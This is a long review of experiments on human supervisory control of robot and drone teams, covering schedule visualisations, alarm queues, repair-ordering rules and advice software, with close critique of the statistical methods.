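The poor results with the warnings led to a redesign. Brzezinski and Cummings (2006) tested it on 15 students and young professionals in *Decision Support Design for Workload Mitigation in Human Supervisory Control*. The new timeline marked clashes with dashed outlines and left the rest in full colour. A small bar above the request button showed whether the chance of getting a delay was low, medium or high, depending on how far ahead the target was.

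The main addition was StarVis, a small diagram beside each aircraft's row on the timeline. It starts as a grey rectangle, and triangles grow from it when the software finds scheduling problems in the next 15 minutes. Triangles on the left half stand for late arrivals and those on the right for clashes. Triangles for high-priority targets appear at the top, medium-priority at the side and low-priority at the bottom. A taller triangle means that more targets are affected.

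The operator can also use StarVis to see the likely effect of a delay before requesting it. In an example from Cummings and colleagues, an aircraft will be late for one low-priority target. Three of its other targets, one medium-priority and two low-priority, clash with those of other aircraft. The operator ticks a box beside the medium-priority target's name to see what postponing it would do.

Yellow triangles now show what would happen if the commander agreed to the delay. One of the low-priority clashes would disappear, but the medium-priority clash would remain. The aircraft would still be late for the low-priority target, and it would now also be late for a high-priority target. The operator would probably lose an important target in exchange for a slightly less busy period, so it is better not to ask for the delay. The earlier warnings would have shown the operator the clash and the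 suggestion to postpone a target, but not the late arrival that the delay would cause.

Brzezinski and Cummings tested two versions of StarVis. When a user ticked a box for a target, the one-aircraft version showed the effect only on the aircraft assigned to that target, while the all-aircraft version showed the effects on all four. The all-aircraft version seems more useful, because a delay for one aircraft can create a clash with another. A third group had the redesigned timeline without StarVis.

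People with the one-aircraft version of StarVis scored highest. The overall difference among the three groups was significant (p = .004), as were the one-aircraft version's advantages over the timeline alone (p = .028) and over the all-aircraft version (p = .003). The all-aircraft version did no better than the timeline alone. *Global vs. local decision support for multiple independent UAV schedule management* (Cummings and Brzezinski, 2010) reported the same pattern with a score that deducted points for each delay request.

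All three groups had the dashed outlines and the bar showing the chance of approval, and no one used the old warning display. The experiment therefore tests the value of StarVis, but not whether the other changes solved the original problem. Comparing scores with the first experiment wouldn't show this either, because its participants had military, piloting or drone experience and the new ones had no military experience.

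### Why showing less worked better

The two versions of StarVis looked the same until the operator ticked a box. In the all-aircraft version, triangles could then appear or change on all four diagrams, so the operator had to look at each one, work out which problems were new and decide whether the overall schedule had improved. In the one-aircraft version, the operator had only one diagram to check.

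The one-aircraft version also made it easier to compare options. If targets belonging to two aircraft clashed, the operator could tick both and see how postponing each target would affect its own aircraft. In the all-aircraft version, ticking both boxes showed the combined effect of the two delays, so to compare them people had to tick one box, remember the result, clear it and try the other. They switched boxes on and off an average of 18.2 times, compared with 8.7 in the one-aircraft version.

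An operator using the one-aircraft version could create a clash for another aircraft without any warning from StarVis, so the missing information must sometimes have mattered. But a clash might be manageable, and operators had little time to search for the best schedule. Cummings and Brzezinski argued that the simpler version gave people enough information to make a reasonable choice quickly.

The best performers concentrated on preventing late arrivals and generally left clashes alone. Among people with the one-aircraft version or no StarVis, those who prevented more late arrivals scored higher, with a correlation of about 0.7 in each group, but there was almost no relationship among people with the all-aircraft version. Users of that version may have put their effort into less important problems, although the groups were so small that these correlations are very imprecise.

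Comments from the participants make it less certain that StarVis caused the better results. The highest scorer had the one-aircraft version but reported hardly using it, having worked out the same things without it. Another participant found the late-arrival information useful but said that the clashes did not influence their planning. Groups averaged five people, so one naturally skilled scheduler could raise a group's results considerably. A larger experiment would reduce this problem, and having each person try every version would largely remove it.

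The one-aircraft version also had a significant advantage in situation awareness, but this is not a separate finding, because the rating overlapped with the performance score. Observers based the rating on how often aircraft stayed in dangerous areas, how long they circled at missed or cancelled targets, how many targets the operator missed through inattention and how many changes to the plan the operator completed. Missed targets and enemy fire also lowered the performance score, so the correlation of 0.83 between the two measures is not surprising.

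In the first experiment, Mitchell and colleagues tried to measure awareness more directly. They asked 12 questions during each session, such as how many targets had slots starting in the next five minutes. The answers did not agree with the observers' ratings, so they discarded the answers and kept the ratings. That was a questionable choice for comparing displays, because a person who understands a situation well but is too busy to act in time will get a low awareness rating if the rating is based on results.

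The ratings are still a useful measure of how well people kept up with the mission. When the number of unexpected changes rose from seven to 13, the ratings did not fall significantly with the one-aircraft version, but they fell sharply in the other two groups. This is the closest the MAUVE experiments come to showing that a display could raise fan-out, because more aircraft would also bring more changes. But a fifth aircraft would add another route to remember and another row to watch, which the busier session did not test.

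In *Decision support visualizations for schedule management of multiple unmanned aerial vehicles*, Brzezinski, Seybold and Cummings tested whether removing the clashes altogether would improve StarVis further. They compared StarVis with BarVis, a bar chart that showed only late arrivals, with current ones in the upper half and those that a delay would cause in the lower half. They reported that StarVis led to better performance and lower perceived workload, but performance with BarVis stayed consistent as the pace increased.

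Cummings and Brzezinski concluded that operators benefit from seeing both late arrivals and clashes, even though the best performers in the earlier test had mostly acted on late arrivals. Knowing about a clash may help operators prepare for a busy minute even if they don't try to reschedule anything. But BarVis also replaced the star with a bar chart, so the display's shape could account for some of the difference. A version of StarVis without its clash triangles would have been a fairer test of whether operators needed that information.

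## Alarms and queues for robots that need help

In MAUVE, aircraft lost the most time when the operator had not noticed that they needed help. An alarm can shorten that delay if the robot can detect its own faults. Lewis, Chien and colleagues considered such detection realistic for faults such as being unable to move or tilting dangerously (*Task Switching and Single vs. Multiple Alarms for Supervisory Control*). The operator can then stop checking every robot and spend the time on those that have called for help. Chien, Lewis and colleagues (2012) tested what happens when robots fail to report some faults (*Effects of Unreliable Automation in Scheduling Operator Attention for Multi-Robot Control*), but the group's two main experiments assumed that robots report every fault.

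When robots use alarms to ask for help, their requests wait in a queue for the operator to handle. Nuclear power plants and aircraft cockpits typically have a separate alarm for every reading that goes out of range, and the operator decides which to deal with first. A forced queue instead shows the operator one robot's request at a time, in an order that the software sets.

This works only if software can direct a person to a particular robot without making the person less efficient. Lewis and colleagues called this assumption the attention scheduling hypothesis. There are good reasons to doubt it, since operators who choose for themselves can finish what they are doing before they switch, or help two robots in the same part of the building one after the other.

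### Why the shortest job should come first

Suppose three robots stop at the same moment and need repairs of 10, 30 and 60 seconds. If the operator repairs them from shortest to longest, they are running again after 10, 40 and 100 seconds, an average of 50 seconds. In reverse order, the times are 60, 90 and 100 seconds, an average of about 83.

The operator works for 100 seconds either way. The order matters because all three robots are out of action during the first repair, but only one is during the last:

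Total downtime = 3 × first repair + 2 × second repair + third repair

The total wait is smallest when the shortest repair comes first. This order cuts the average wait from 50 seconds to about 17 and leaves interaction time in the fan-out formula unchanged.

Robots rarely stop at the same moment. Mau and Dolan, in *Scheduling to Minimize Downtime in Human-Multirobot Supervisory Control*, worked out when an operator should abandon one repair for a shorter one. Suppose an operator is two seconds into a 10-second repair when another robot stops and needs seven seconds of help. If the operator would have to restart the first repair from the beginning, switching would increase total downtime from 25 seconds to 26. In that case, switching reduces total downtime only if the new repair is shorter than the first by more than twice the time between the two faults. Serving short jobs first can also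 leave a robot that needs a long repair waiting a very long time if others keep needing quick ones.

Mau and Dolan then simulated an operator with 25 robots, each of which needed help once in 180 units of time. When every repair took about 15 units, the operator completed 10.9 repairs in that period by working first-come, first-served and 11.6 with their version of shortest-first. When repairs averaged 5, 25 or 45 units, the operator completed 6.6 with first-come, first-served and 11.1 with shortest-first. Dividing neglect time by average interaction time predicted 7.2 in this second case. Mau and Dolan (2007) later concluded in *Scheduling for Humans in Multirobot Supervisory Control* that the original fan-out formula gives a lower bound on the largest practical team, whereas Cummings and Mitchell had treated it as too optimistic.

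The two sides disagree largely because they made different assumptions about people. Mau and Dolan's simulated operator always followed the software's order and lost no time to inattention. Measuring performance by the number of completed repairs also rewards choosing short ones. Twenty-five repairs averaging 25 time units would take 625 units, but only 180 were available, so the operator completed more repairs partly by leaving the long ones undone. An operator with a permanent team of 11 would have to do the long repairs too.

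Shortest-first also treats all robots as equally important and assumes that they can't solve their own problems while they wait. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) drops both assumptions for software agents that share one person's attention. If only the person can answer the agents' questions and every answer takes equally long, the person should answer the most important question first. But if an agent may find the answer itself after asking, the best order changes. Similarly, a rover that may free itself could be a poor choice to help first, even if the repair would be quick.

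### Six robots with equally difficult faults

Researchers at the University of Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon University tested the hypothesis in a simulated search for disaster victims. Wheeled robots explored an office building along preset routes while the operator watched small pictures from their cameras. When the operator spotted a victim, they selected the robot, worked out its position and which way its camera faced, and marked the victim on a map. When a robot developed a fault, the operator had to drive it by hand to the next point on its route, where it could continue on its own.

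In the first experiment, originally reported in *Effects of Alarms on Control of Robot Teams* (Chien, Wang and colleagues, 2011), the operator supervised six robots using one of three displays. Without alarms, the operator had to notice a stopped robot on the map or in its camera picture. With all alarms, a panel listed every robot and showed any with a problem in yellow. The first-come forced queue showed only the earliest unresolved fault. The next one appeared once the operator had fixed that robot or pressed a button to declare it beyond recovery.

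Lewis and colleagues analysed results from 30 people with no experience of controlling robots. Each person spent 15 minutes with each display. The faults were all equally difficult, so the order of repairs should not have mattered. If the hypothesis was right, people should have done as well with the forced queue as with the display that showed all alarms.

The first three rows below are totals for a session, and the last is the average time per victim:

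| Time measured (s) | No alarms | All alarms | First-come queue |
|---|---|---|---|
| From a fault to selecting the robot | 1,210 | 933 | 1,120 |
| From a victim coming into view to selecting the robot | 1,559 | 1,303 | 1,548 |
| Neglect time | 1,629 | 1,741 | 1,887 |
| From selecting the robot to marking the victim | 14.9 | 17.6 | 16.0 |

The display made no significant difference to the area covered, the number of victims found or the workload ratings. But people with all alarms responded to faults 23 percent faster than people without alarms (p = .021). They also responded faster to victims (p = .025), even though the panel gave no information about victims. Presumably they spent less time checking for stopped robots and more time watching the cameras.

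The faster response to faults may have saved too little time to affect the search. Six robots running for 15 minutes provide 5,400 seconds of robot time. If the totals cover all six, faults awaited attention for about 22 percent of that time without alarms and 17 percent with them. The difference is less than five extra minutes of work across all six robots.

The evidence against the forced queue is weaker. People with the queue took longer to respond to victims than people shown all alarms, but the difference was only narrowly significant (p = .041) and was one result among several measures and three displays. For faults, Lewis and colleagues reported a significant difference only between showing all alarms and showing none.

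The fault measure may also favour the full panel, because it recorded the time until the operator selected the robot, not until the robot was working again. Operators who could see two alarms could look quickly at both robots before repairing either. Operators with the forced queue would not have known about the second alarm.

The times for marking victims are hard to interpret. People took longer when the display showed all alarms than when it showed none (p = .025), but the overall difference among the displays was not significant, and the paper's summary table lists the opposite result.

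### Eight robots and four kinds of fault

Chien, Lewis and colleagues (2012) ran a second experiment in *Scheduling Operator Attention for Multi-Robot Control*, in which the order of repairs should matter. Thirty people supervised eight robots. A robot could get stuck against an obstacle, respond to steering two or three seconds late, lose its live camera picture or stop updating its position on the map. In a trial with ten people, map faults took longest to fix, followed by delayed steering. Stuck robots and camera faults were quickest to fix.

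Each person worked for 15 minutes with all alarms, 15 with a first-come queue and 15 with a shortest-first queue. The researchers told them that finding victims was the main task and fixing robots came second. Lewis and colleagues give these averages:

| Measure | All alarms | First-come queue | Shortest-first queue | Significant differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance travelled (m) | 321 | 293 | 310 | None |
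| Victims in view but never marked | 15 | 11 | 13 | Between every pair |
| False marks | 1.13 | 2.0 | 1.2 | First-come worse than both others |
| Faults fixed | 17.8 | 15.7 | 17.0 | All alarms better than first-come |
| From selecting a robot to marking a victim (s) | 389 | 583 | 478 | All alarms faster than first-come |

As with six robots, the area covered and the number of victims found did not differ. The times taken to respond to a fault and to repair it did not differ either. A mark counted as false if it was more than two metres from any victim or if it repeated a mark for the same victim.

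The clearest test of the order is to compare the two forced queues, since neither let the operator choose which robot to help next. With shortest-first, people fixed 1.3 more faults, an 8 percent improvement that narrowly missed significance (p = .057), and made fewer false marks, but they missed more victims. Shortest-first therefore probably helped with repairs.

People who saw all the alarms were not choosing the shortest repairs, according to *Robust Human Interaction with Robotic Swarms* (Sycara, 2016), a presentation by one of the researchers. So the shortest-first queue should also have done better than the display with all alarms. But people with all alarms fixed slightly more faults than people with the shortest-first queue, although the difference was not significant.

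Operators found about the same number of victims with every display, although they missed four more with all alarms than with the first-come queue. Lewis and colleagues suggested that monitoring the panel and choosing which robot to help left operators less attention for the cameras. But about four more victims must also have come into view with all alarms, possibly because the robots spent more time moving. Operators therefore marked a smaller share of the victims they could have seen.

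People rated their frustration significantly higher with the full panel than with either forced queue, but overall workload ratings did not differ. An employer choosing a display for long shifts might accept slightly fewer repairs in return for less frustration, though 15-minute sessions are weak evidence about a full working day.

The researchers first concluded, in 2012, that software can schedule an operator's attention effectively, because the shortest-first queue did not differ significantly from the best display on any measure except missed victims. In 2014, Lewis and colleagues concluded instead that the two experiments failed to confirm the attention scheduling hypothesis. The later conclusion is fairer, because the original prediction was that shortest-first would perform best. The lack of a significant difference is also weaker evidence than it sounds, since an experiment with 30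 people can easily miss a small effect.

Shortest-first may have had few chances to help, however. People fixed one fault every 50 to 57 seconds on average, and the software could choose a better order only when at least two robots were waiting and needed repairs of different lengths. A record of how often that happened would show whether people rarely got a better order or got one and didn't benefit from it.

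### Loss of choice, reorienting and hidden alarms

Lewis and colleagues suggested that people switch between robots less efficiently when they can't choose which robot comes next. Research on simpler tasks gives this little support. According to *Action-Effect Associations in Voluntary and Cued Task-Switching*, people usually perform freely chosen tasks more slowly than assigned ones, probably because they first have to decide what to do. The frustration ratings don't fit well either, because the forced queues should have been more frustrating than the full panel if people disliked losing the choice.

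In *Scaled Autonomy* (2019), pilot users also preferred being switched automatically to a robot over seeing all the robots with a suggested one highlighted. The second display tended to confuse them. But the software was predicting which robot the user would choose. People may accept losing control more readily when the software picks the robot they would have picked than when it sends them to the one whose request came first.

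Gao, Cummings and Solovey compared suggested and enforced switches more directly in *Modeling Teamwork in Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, using the same search simulator. Forty-eight people worked in pairs with 24 robots. Under both arrangements, an operator who had spent 30 seconds on one robot heard a beep and saw a suggestion to move on. Under the enforced arrangement, the system also switched the operator to another robot five seconds later. Neither arrangement changed how many victims people found.

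When pairs divided the robots equally, victims waited an average of 88 seconds to be marked with suggestions, 103 without them and 129 with enforced switches. Pairs who shared all 24 robots showed no significant difference. Gao and colleagues thought that enforced switches interrupted people's work and made them spend time reorienting themselves. But the software picked the next robot at random, so the delay could have come from a bad choice or a badly timed interruption. The result does not establish that people work worse whenever software chooses for them. The forced queues in the earlier experiments were less disruptive because operators could finish a repair before the next request appeared.

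Reorienting could also explain the weak results of those queues. An operator who switches to a nearby robot may recognise the same corridor or doorway, but one who switches to a distant robot has to check the map again. If operators who saw all the alarms tended to choose nearby robots, they would have spent less time reorienting than those who had to follow a queue.

In *Task Switching and Cognitively Compatible guidance for Control of Multiple Robots*, Lewis, Chien and colleagues tested whether people did better with all alarms because they chose nearby robots. They went back to both experiments and measured the straight-line distance between each robot an operator selected and the one before it. With six robots, switches covered about 8 percent more distance with all alarms than without alarms, and 6 percent more with the first-come queue. The two alarm displays did not differ significantly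 (p = .457). With eight robots, the three displays did not differ significantly (p = .177). Choosing nearby robots therefore does not explain why people did better with all alarms.

This is fairly good evidence against that particular explanation, but it doesn't rule out that operators lost time reorienting. Lewis and colleagues had to include every switch, because they couldn't tell whether an operator had selected a robot to repair it or to look for a victim. Switches to look for victims could have hidden a difference in the switches for repairs. Straight-line distance also ignores walls, so two robots in adjacent rooms may count as close while their cameras show nothing in common. Even at the same distance, a switch could take longer with a forced queue if the operator had no warning of which robot would come next.

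That last possibility points to a problem with the experiments, which is that the forced queues chose a robot for the operator and also hid all the other alarms. Someone who can see every alarm can plan the next repair while finishing the current one, or notice that half the team has stopped and pause the search for victims. With a forced queue, an operator who puts off a difficult repair takes longer to learn about every fault behind it. Lewis and colleagues recognised that the queues gave people little information about the rest of the team, and suggested that people might have ignored requests that conflicted with their own plans.

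To separate these effects, researchers could show every alarm and mark the one to answer first, then compare that display with a forced queue in the same order. If people did better with the full list, hiding the other alarms would explain the forced queue's worse results. In *Attention Allocation for Human Multi-Robot Control*, Chien, Lin and colleagues (2018) instead used a statistical model to infer operators' mental states from their behaviour. They found fundamental differences between the types of queue, which supports the idea that the displays changed how people worked, even where their final results were similar.

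### What the experiments leave unknown about fan-out

Neither experiment shows whether alarms let one person supervise more robots, because each used a single team size. Comparing the six-robot experiment with the eight-robot one wouldn't answer the question, because the faults and training also differed. The eight-robot experiment had no sessions without alarms, so the comparison can't show whether alarms helped more with the larger team.

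The measured neglect times can't fill this gap, because a long time could mean either that the robots were working well or that the operator was ignoring them. People left robots unattended longest with the first-come queue, so putting those times directly into the fan-out formula would make that queue look better.

Alarms may well matter more in larger teams, where checking every robot takes longer. Forced queues might also matter more, because choosing among ten alarms is harder than choosing between two and could take time that a good queue would save. Lewis and colleagues thought that forced queues might work better in such conditions. An experiment with larger teams could test this. Software that models the whole mission could also account for more than the length of each repair.

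Each extra robot also adds a camera to watch, and fault alarms don't reduce that work. Sycara described a separate queue for pictures, in which software picks the frames showing the most unseen ground. Ten still frames covered 70 percent of the area in six 15-minute videos. People using this queue made fewer errors and did not find fewer victims, and Sycara concluded that they could take on more robots. If watching the cameras is the main limit on team size, the picture queue may raise fan-out more than a better order of repairs would.

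Another option is to make robots ask for help less often. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026), a robot learned when to alert its operator from its own progress and the results of earlier help. In user studies with simulated and real robots, it explored more effectively with fewer alerts, and operators had less work. The study left the case of several robots competing for one operator to future work. *Reverse to Advance* proposes staggering the times when robots practise, so that fewer need help at once, but did not measure the benefit. Fewer or better-spaced requests should shorten the queue whatever order the operator answers them in.

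## Software that chooses the next robot

The forced queues ordered requests by arrival time or repair time. Neither order reflects how much a repair would help the mission. In RESCU, the operator should quickly attend to a robot waiting outside for a destination in the first minute, but near the end should leave it there and get the others out. Software could give better directions if it could estimate how each choice would affect the final score.

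Researchers have two main ways to make software choose which robot the operator should help next. They can simulate the whole team, including the operator, and search for the order of priority that scores best. They can also record which robots a person chooses to help in a small team and use those choices to predict which robot the same person would want to help in a larger one.

### Searching for the best order

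Crandall and colleagues took the first approach. They built their simulation from four things measured in people supervising eight robots in RESCU: how a robot's situation changes while the operator helps it, how it changes when the robot is alone, how long the operator takes to pick the next robot, and which robot the operator picks. They then kept the first three as measured and replaced the operator's picks with different selection rules.

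To keep the search manageable, the researchers gave each minute of the eight-minute mission its own priority order, which ranked robots by situation, such as waiting for a destination or ready to pick up a token. Robots making good progress always came last, which left four situations and 24 ways to order them. Over eight minutes, that makes 24⁸ possible strategies, or about 110 billion.

There were too many possible strategies to simulate them all, so the researchers used a genetic algorithm. It scores a group of 35 strategies, keeps the best two and fills the next group by altering and combining strategies, favouring those that scored well. It then repeats these steps.

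Most of the resulting strategy made sense. It gave low priority to sending more robots into the building in the last three minutes, a mistake that had lost operators many robots. But it also favoured changing robots' routes in the first minute, when most operators were busy sending robots in, and Crandall and colleagues could not see why that would help.

The simulation predicted that operators who followed this strategy would collect more than one extra token, lose less than half as many robots, and score nearly three points higher.

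### Guided and automatic selection

Twelve students and postdoctoral researchers then tried the strategy with eight robots. Each completed a mission in all three of these modes, after practising with each one:

| Mode | Who picks the next robot | Choices that matched the strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | The operator, from a list showing each robot's likely next task | About 50% |
| Guided | The operator, from the same list with recommended robots in orange | About 60% |
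| Automatic | The software, each time the operator clicks "Next" | Over 95% |

Picking robots at random would have matched the strategy about 30 percent of the time. In the guided and automatic modes, operators could untick a robot to stop the software from recommending or selecting it.

The predicted gain did not appear. Average scores were lowest in the automatic mode, but the three modes did not differ significantly (F(2,33) = 0.50, p = .609). The F value compares differences between modes with the variation within each mode, and chance alone tends to produce a value near 1.

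The test was flawed because it treated the 36 scores as though they came from 36 different people, when they came from twelve people who each did three missions. The 33 in F(2,33) shows this, since it is the 36 scores minus the three modes. Someone who is good at RESCU will probably do well in every mode, and a test that accounts for this would have F(2,22). It would compare each person's scores with one another, so consistent differences in skill between people would not hide an effect of the mode.

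The published test could therefore have missed a real difference, but its F is so small that the conclusion probably stands. The better test would reach significance only if consistent differences between people explained about 90 percent of the variation that the published test treated as noise. Still, twelve people are too few to rule out a modest benefit or harm.

### Why the prediction failed

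Part of the problem was that an upgrade between the two experiments had made the computer mouse's scroll wheel more sensitive, which cut the average time to find a city on the map from 20 seconds to 15. This raised scores independently of the strategy, so Crandall and colleagues had to update the simulation with the new times. The updated simulation still predicted significantly more tokens than people collected in the automatic mode.

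The remaining error came largely from assuming that changing how robots were picked would change nothing else. Interactions in the automatic mode took about 1.6 seconds longer than in the manual mode and 1.0 second longer than in the guided mode. Crandall and colleagues thought that people needed time to understand the situation of a robot they had not chosen. An operator who helped robots 40 times during a mission would lose 64 seconds compared with the manual mode, more than an eighth of the time available.

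The true loss may be smaller. In the manual mode, an operator can work out what a robot needs before clicking on it, and the simulation counts that as time spent choosing. In the automatic mode, the operator does this thinking after the click, and it counts as interaction time. Some of the 1.6 seconds may therefore have moved from choosing time to interaction time.

When the researchers put the longer interactions into the simulation, its predictions matched the results. This supports their explanation, but the simulation has a practical weakness, because they had to test the aid on people before they could predict how well it would work.

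Participants rated their workload significantly lower in the automatic mode than in the guided mode (p = .002) or the manual mode (p = .020). Yet eight of the 12 liked the automatic mode least, and many were frustrated that they could not pick the robot they wanted. Eight preferred the guided mode, although three-quarters of the participants did not consider its recommendations ideal or important. Several said the orange highlighting had drawn their attention to a robot they might otherwise have missed, so the recommendations may have been more useful as alerts than as a guide to which robot to choose next.

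Crandall and colleagues concluded that such software should guide operators without dictating their choices. The operators' preferences support this, but their scores do not, because neither guiding nor dictating did better than the manual mode.

### Learning from the operator's choices

*Scaled Autonomy* took the second approach, which needs no simulation of the mission. It gives each robot a score for how much the operator would want to take control of it, based only on that robot's situation. A formula called the Luce choice model turns the scores into probabilities:

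Probability of choosing a robot = e^(its score) / sum of e^(score) for all robots

If three robots score 2, 1 and 0, the formula gives probabilities of about 67, 24 and 9 percent that the operator will choose them. The software records many choices and adjusts a small neural network until its scores make those choices as likely as possible under the formula.

The Luce model compares robots with each other. If two robots are in trouble and the operator helps the worse one, the model treats that choice only as evidence that the worse one needed help more. A simpler program that sorts robots into "helped" and "not helped" would treat the other robot as an example of one that was fine.

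To test this, the researchers used a computer program in place of the operator, so they knew which robot it was programmed to prefer. After training with four robots, the Luce version picked that robot out of 12 in 79 percent of cases, compared with 32 percent for the simpler version.

Twelve people then used the system in a video game, where robots had to get through three rooms of hazards to reach a goal. Each person first drove one robot, and the software trained the other robots to imitate that person's driving, though imperfectly. Next, the person supervised four robots and chose freely which to control, and these choices became training data. Finally, the person supervised 12 robots, sometimes choosing which to control and sometimes letting the software choose. When the software chose, it switched the person to the highest-scoring robot every 15 steps of the game.

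The teams performed significantly better with automatic switching (F(1,184) = 12.96, p < .001). But the test must have treated each trial as a separate observation, because 12 people are too few to give 184 degrees of freedom. Each person completed eight trials under each arrangement, or 192 in all. Eight good trials from one person are weaker evidence than one good trial from each of eight people, because that one person may happen to suit the system.

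The same paper analysed its questionnaire with F(1,11), which has the correct degrees of freedom for 12 people under two arrangements. If automatic switching helped everyone about equally, the performance result would still be significant with those degrees of freedom, at a p-value of about .004. If some people gained a lot and others little, the evidence would be weaker. The gain is probably real, but it is less certain than p < .001 implies.

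Participants also found the robots easier to guide with automatic switching. They rated the ease of guiding the robots 4.50 out of 7 with it and 2.92 without it. They felt more successful with it too, but after the researchers showed them their scores, their ratings of success with and without it no longer differed significantly.

The manual arrangement may have been easy to beat. People could see all 12 robots, but *Scaled Autonomy* describes no alerts to show which ones were in trouble. RESCU's manual mode had such alerts. A simple alarm might have provided some of the same benefit in the game.

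Another limitation of learning from the operator is that the software can at best match that person's judgement. This is useful when people know which robot needs help but can't watch them all. In RESCU, however, most operators sent too many robots into the building, and software trained on their choices would probably do the same. People may also choose differently in small teams, where they have time for minor problems. *Scaled Autonomy* left for future work tasks in which preferences change with team size.

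### Why one group wanted suggestions and the other did not

Most of Crandall and colleagues' participants preferred suggestions, whereas the pilot users of *Scaled Autonomy* preferred automatic switching. The pilot finding is weaker evidence because it comes from a footnote that gives neither the number of users nor their scores. However, one of the RESCU participants also found highlighted suggestions confusing, as the pilot users did, and ignored them for that reason.

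The tasks could explain much of the difference. RESCU's robots shared a building, a map and a deadline, so an operator might have a plan involving several of them, which an automatic switch could interrupt. In the video game, each robot was in a separate copy of the environment, so helping one had no effect on the others, and people had less reason to care which robot they helped next.

Joining a robot partway through its task was probably also easier in the game. The user needed to see the robot's surroundings and steer it briefly, and the robot then continued by itself. In RESCU, the operator had to work out where a robot was going, whether it could get out in time, and which tokens other robots were already fetching.

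Suggestions also take time to use. People in the game had to find the highlighted robot among 12 moving pictures, decide whether they agreed and switch to it. In RESCU, the highlighting appeared on a short list of buttons that people were already using. Automatic switching therefore saved people more effort in the game than in RESCU and made them lose less context.

Users may also have found tailored software easier to accept. In the game, one user's version favoured robots near the goal and another's favoured robots near health packs, where the robots each user had trained tended to fail. Everyone in RESCU received the same strategy, including its puzzling advice for the first minute.

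No experiment has separated these explanations. Researchers could do so by testing personal and shared strategies in both tasks, each with suggestions and with automatic switching. The two studies' results conflict only on what people like, because *Scaled Autonomy* did not report how well people performed with suggestions, and performance in RESCU did not differ significantly between the two modes.

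### Telling operators when to move on

Software can also signal only when to switch away from the current robot and let the operator choose the next one. Gao and colleagues compared suggested switches of this kind with enforced ones. They chose a limit of 30 seconds with one robot based on earlier studies. In one, the chance of finding a target declined after about 26 seconds of searching. In another, people took about 35 seconds on average to mark a victim after selecting a robot.

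The second figure may explain why enforced switches did badly. They came at 35 seconds, just when an average operator would be finishing. Some people probably lost a victim they were about to mark and had to find the robot again.

Under both arrangements, operators steered robots by hand more often but for shorter periods, and took less time to mark a victim after selecting a robot. The time they saved on each robot did not help them find more victims.

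The evidence that suggestions helped is weaker than the average waits imply. In pairs who divided the robots equally, the average wait was 15 seconds shorter with suggestions, but the standard deviation was about 59 seconds with or without them. With 24 people, a difference that small could easily be due to chance. The overall result was significant (p = .024), but probably more because waits were longer with enforced switches than because they were shorter with suggestions.

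This test also treated each person's three sessions as if they came from different people. A test that compared each person's sessions with one another might give clearer evidence for or against the suggestions.

### Advice on what to do next

The strongest results come from software that recommends an action as well as a robot. Rosenfeld, Agmon and colleagues (2017) tested such software with one operator and ten robots in *Intelligent Agent Supporting Human-Multi-Robot Team Collaboration*. The software might advise the operator to free a stuck robot, check an object that a robot had detected, or spread out robots that were too close together. It gave one piece of advice at a time, both as text above the main camera picture and as a spoken message.

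For each action the operator could take now, the software estimates how long an average person would need and how the robots' situation would change. It then recommends the action with the best expected result, which in a search task is the shortest expected time until the robots find the next object.

The researchers estimated that time by running 150 one-hour simulations in each of two environments, with robots that never broke down and needed no operator. This took little effort but was unrealistic, since real robots break down, which is why they need an operator. Another 30 people provided the times for completing each action.

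Forty-four people then searched for green objects, once with the advice and once without, a week apart. Half the participants in this sort of design start with the aid, so practice should not favour either condition. The real robots searched an office floor for 15 minutes, and the simulated ones searched for 40 minutes:

| Setting | People | Objects found without advice | Objects found with advice | Idle robot time without advice (s) | Idle robot time with advice (s) |
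|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated office | 16 | 31.2 | 37.7 | 1,860 | 1,540 |
| Simulated factory yard | 16 | 30.1 | 34.1 | 1,455 | 1,053 |
| Real office | 12 | 7.0 | 14.1 | 3,244 | 2,720 |

All these differences were significant, and 40 of the 44 people found more objects with the advice. Average workload ratings were also lower in all three settings, but none of those differences was significant at the .05 level.

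This was a fairly demanding test of the advice, because operators without it still had alarms. A robot in trouble blinked and played a spoken message, and a list showed every open request in order of arrival. The software advised operators which request to handle but left the others visible. This avoids a weakness of the forced queues, which hid all alarms but one.

Shorter waits explain only part of the benefit. The advice reduced idle time by 524 seconds, about 6 percent of the 9,000 seconds of robot time that ten real robots provide in 15 minutes. Yet people found twice as many objects, and the robots covered about 50 percent more area (462 square metres compared with 305). Some of the gain therefore probably came from sending robots to better places and checking objects sooner. The experiment can't show how much came from choosing the right robot.

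Rosenfeld and colleagues suggested that the advice helped more with real robots because people felt more pressure. Some said they were afraid of damaging the robots. The simulated office also left less room for improvement, since people with advice found nearly all of its 40 objects.

### Looking further ahead

In a second task, a person in a simulated warehouse packed orders and dealt with stuck robots and fallen products. Here the researchers could test whether planning more than one action ahead helped. Software that plans two actions ahead can choose a first action whose benefit appears only after the second, but the number of sequences to consider grows quickly. The software could give 520 possible pieces of advice, which makes up to 270,400 sequences of two and about 141 million of three. Ruling out impossible actions reduced the number, but the software still could not plan four steps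 ahead fast enough.

People had 12.5 minutes to pack up to 26 orders. The first group packed an average of 24 with one-step advice and 22 without advice. A second group packed 25 with two-step advice and 23.8 with one-step advice. A third group, which had a different series of orders, packed 21.2 with three-step advice and 18.4 with two-step advice. All three differences were significant. Workload ratings did not differ significantly, so there was no evidence that the advice freed up attention.

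The second group, computer science students, followed 91.6 percent of one-step advice but only 80.6 percent of two-step advice, even though the two-step advice was better. Rosenfeld and colleagues thought the reasons for the longer plans might be harder to see. The third group, students of other subjects, followed over 98 percent of both kinds.

In the search task, people followed over 95 percent of the advice, while RESCU's guided mode raised the share of choices that matched the strategy by only about ten percentage points. The figures aren't directly comparable, because Rosenfeld and colleagues counted any advised action people took while the advice was on the screen, including some they would have taken anyway. Still, advice to free a particular stuck robot is easier to judge than an orange button that reflects a plan for the whole mission.

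A cruder version of the warehouse software shows that following advice does not in itself improve performance. While collecting training data, the researchers gave people advice in order of arrival and paid them a small bonus each time they followed it. They packed fewer than eight orders on average. The bonus may have hurt performance as much as the order of the advice did, because it rewarded people for following advice even when they could see something more useful to do.

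### Newer tests of advice

In *Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration*, Barr, Levy and colleagues (2025) tried to remove the unrealistic assumption that robots never break down. They recorded a small number of people supervising six simulated drones, then generated about 1,000 artificial runs by varying those people's actions. The artificial operators took as long over each action as the real ones and made mistakes at similar rates. A machine-learning model trained on these runs estimated the long-term value of each possible action, and the system showed the operator the three actions with the highest estimates.

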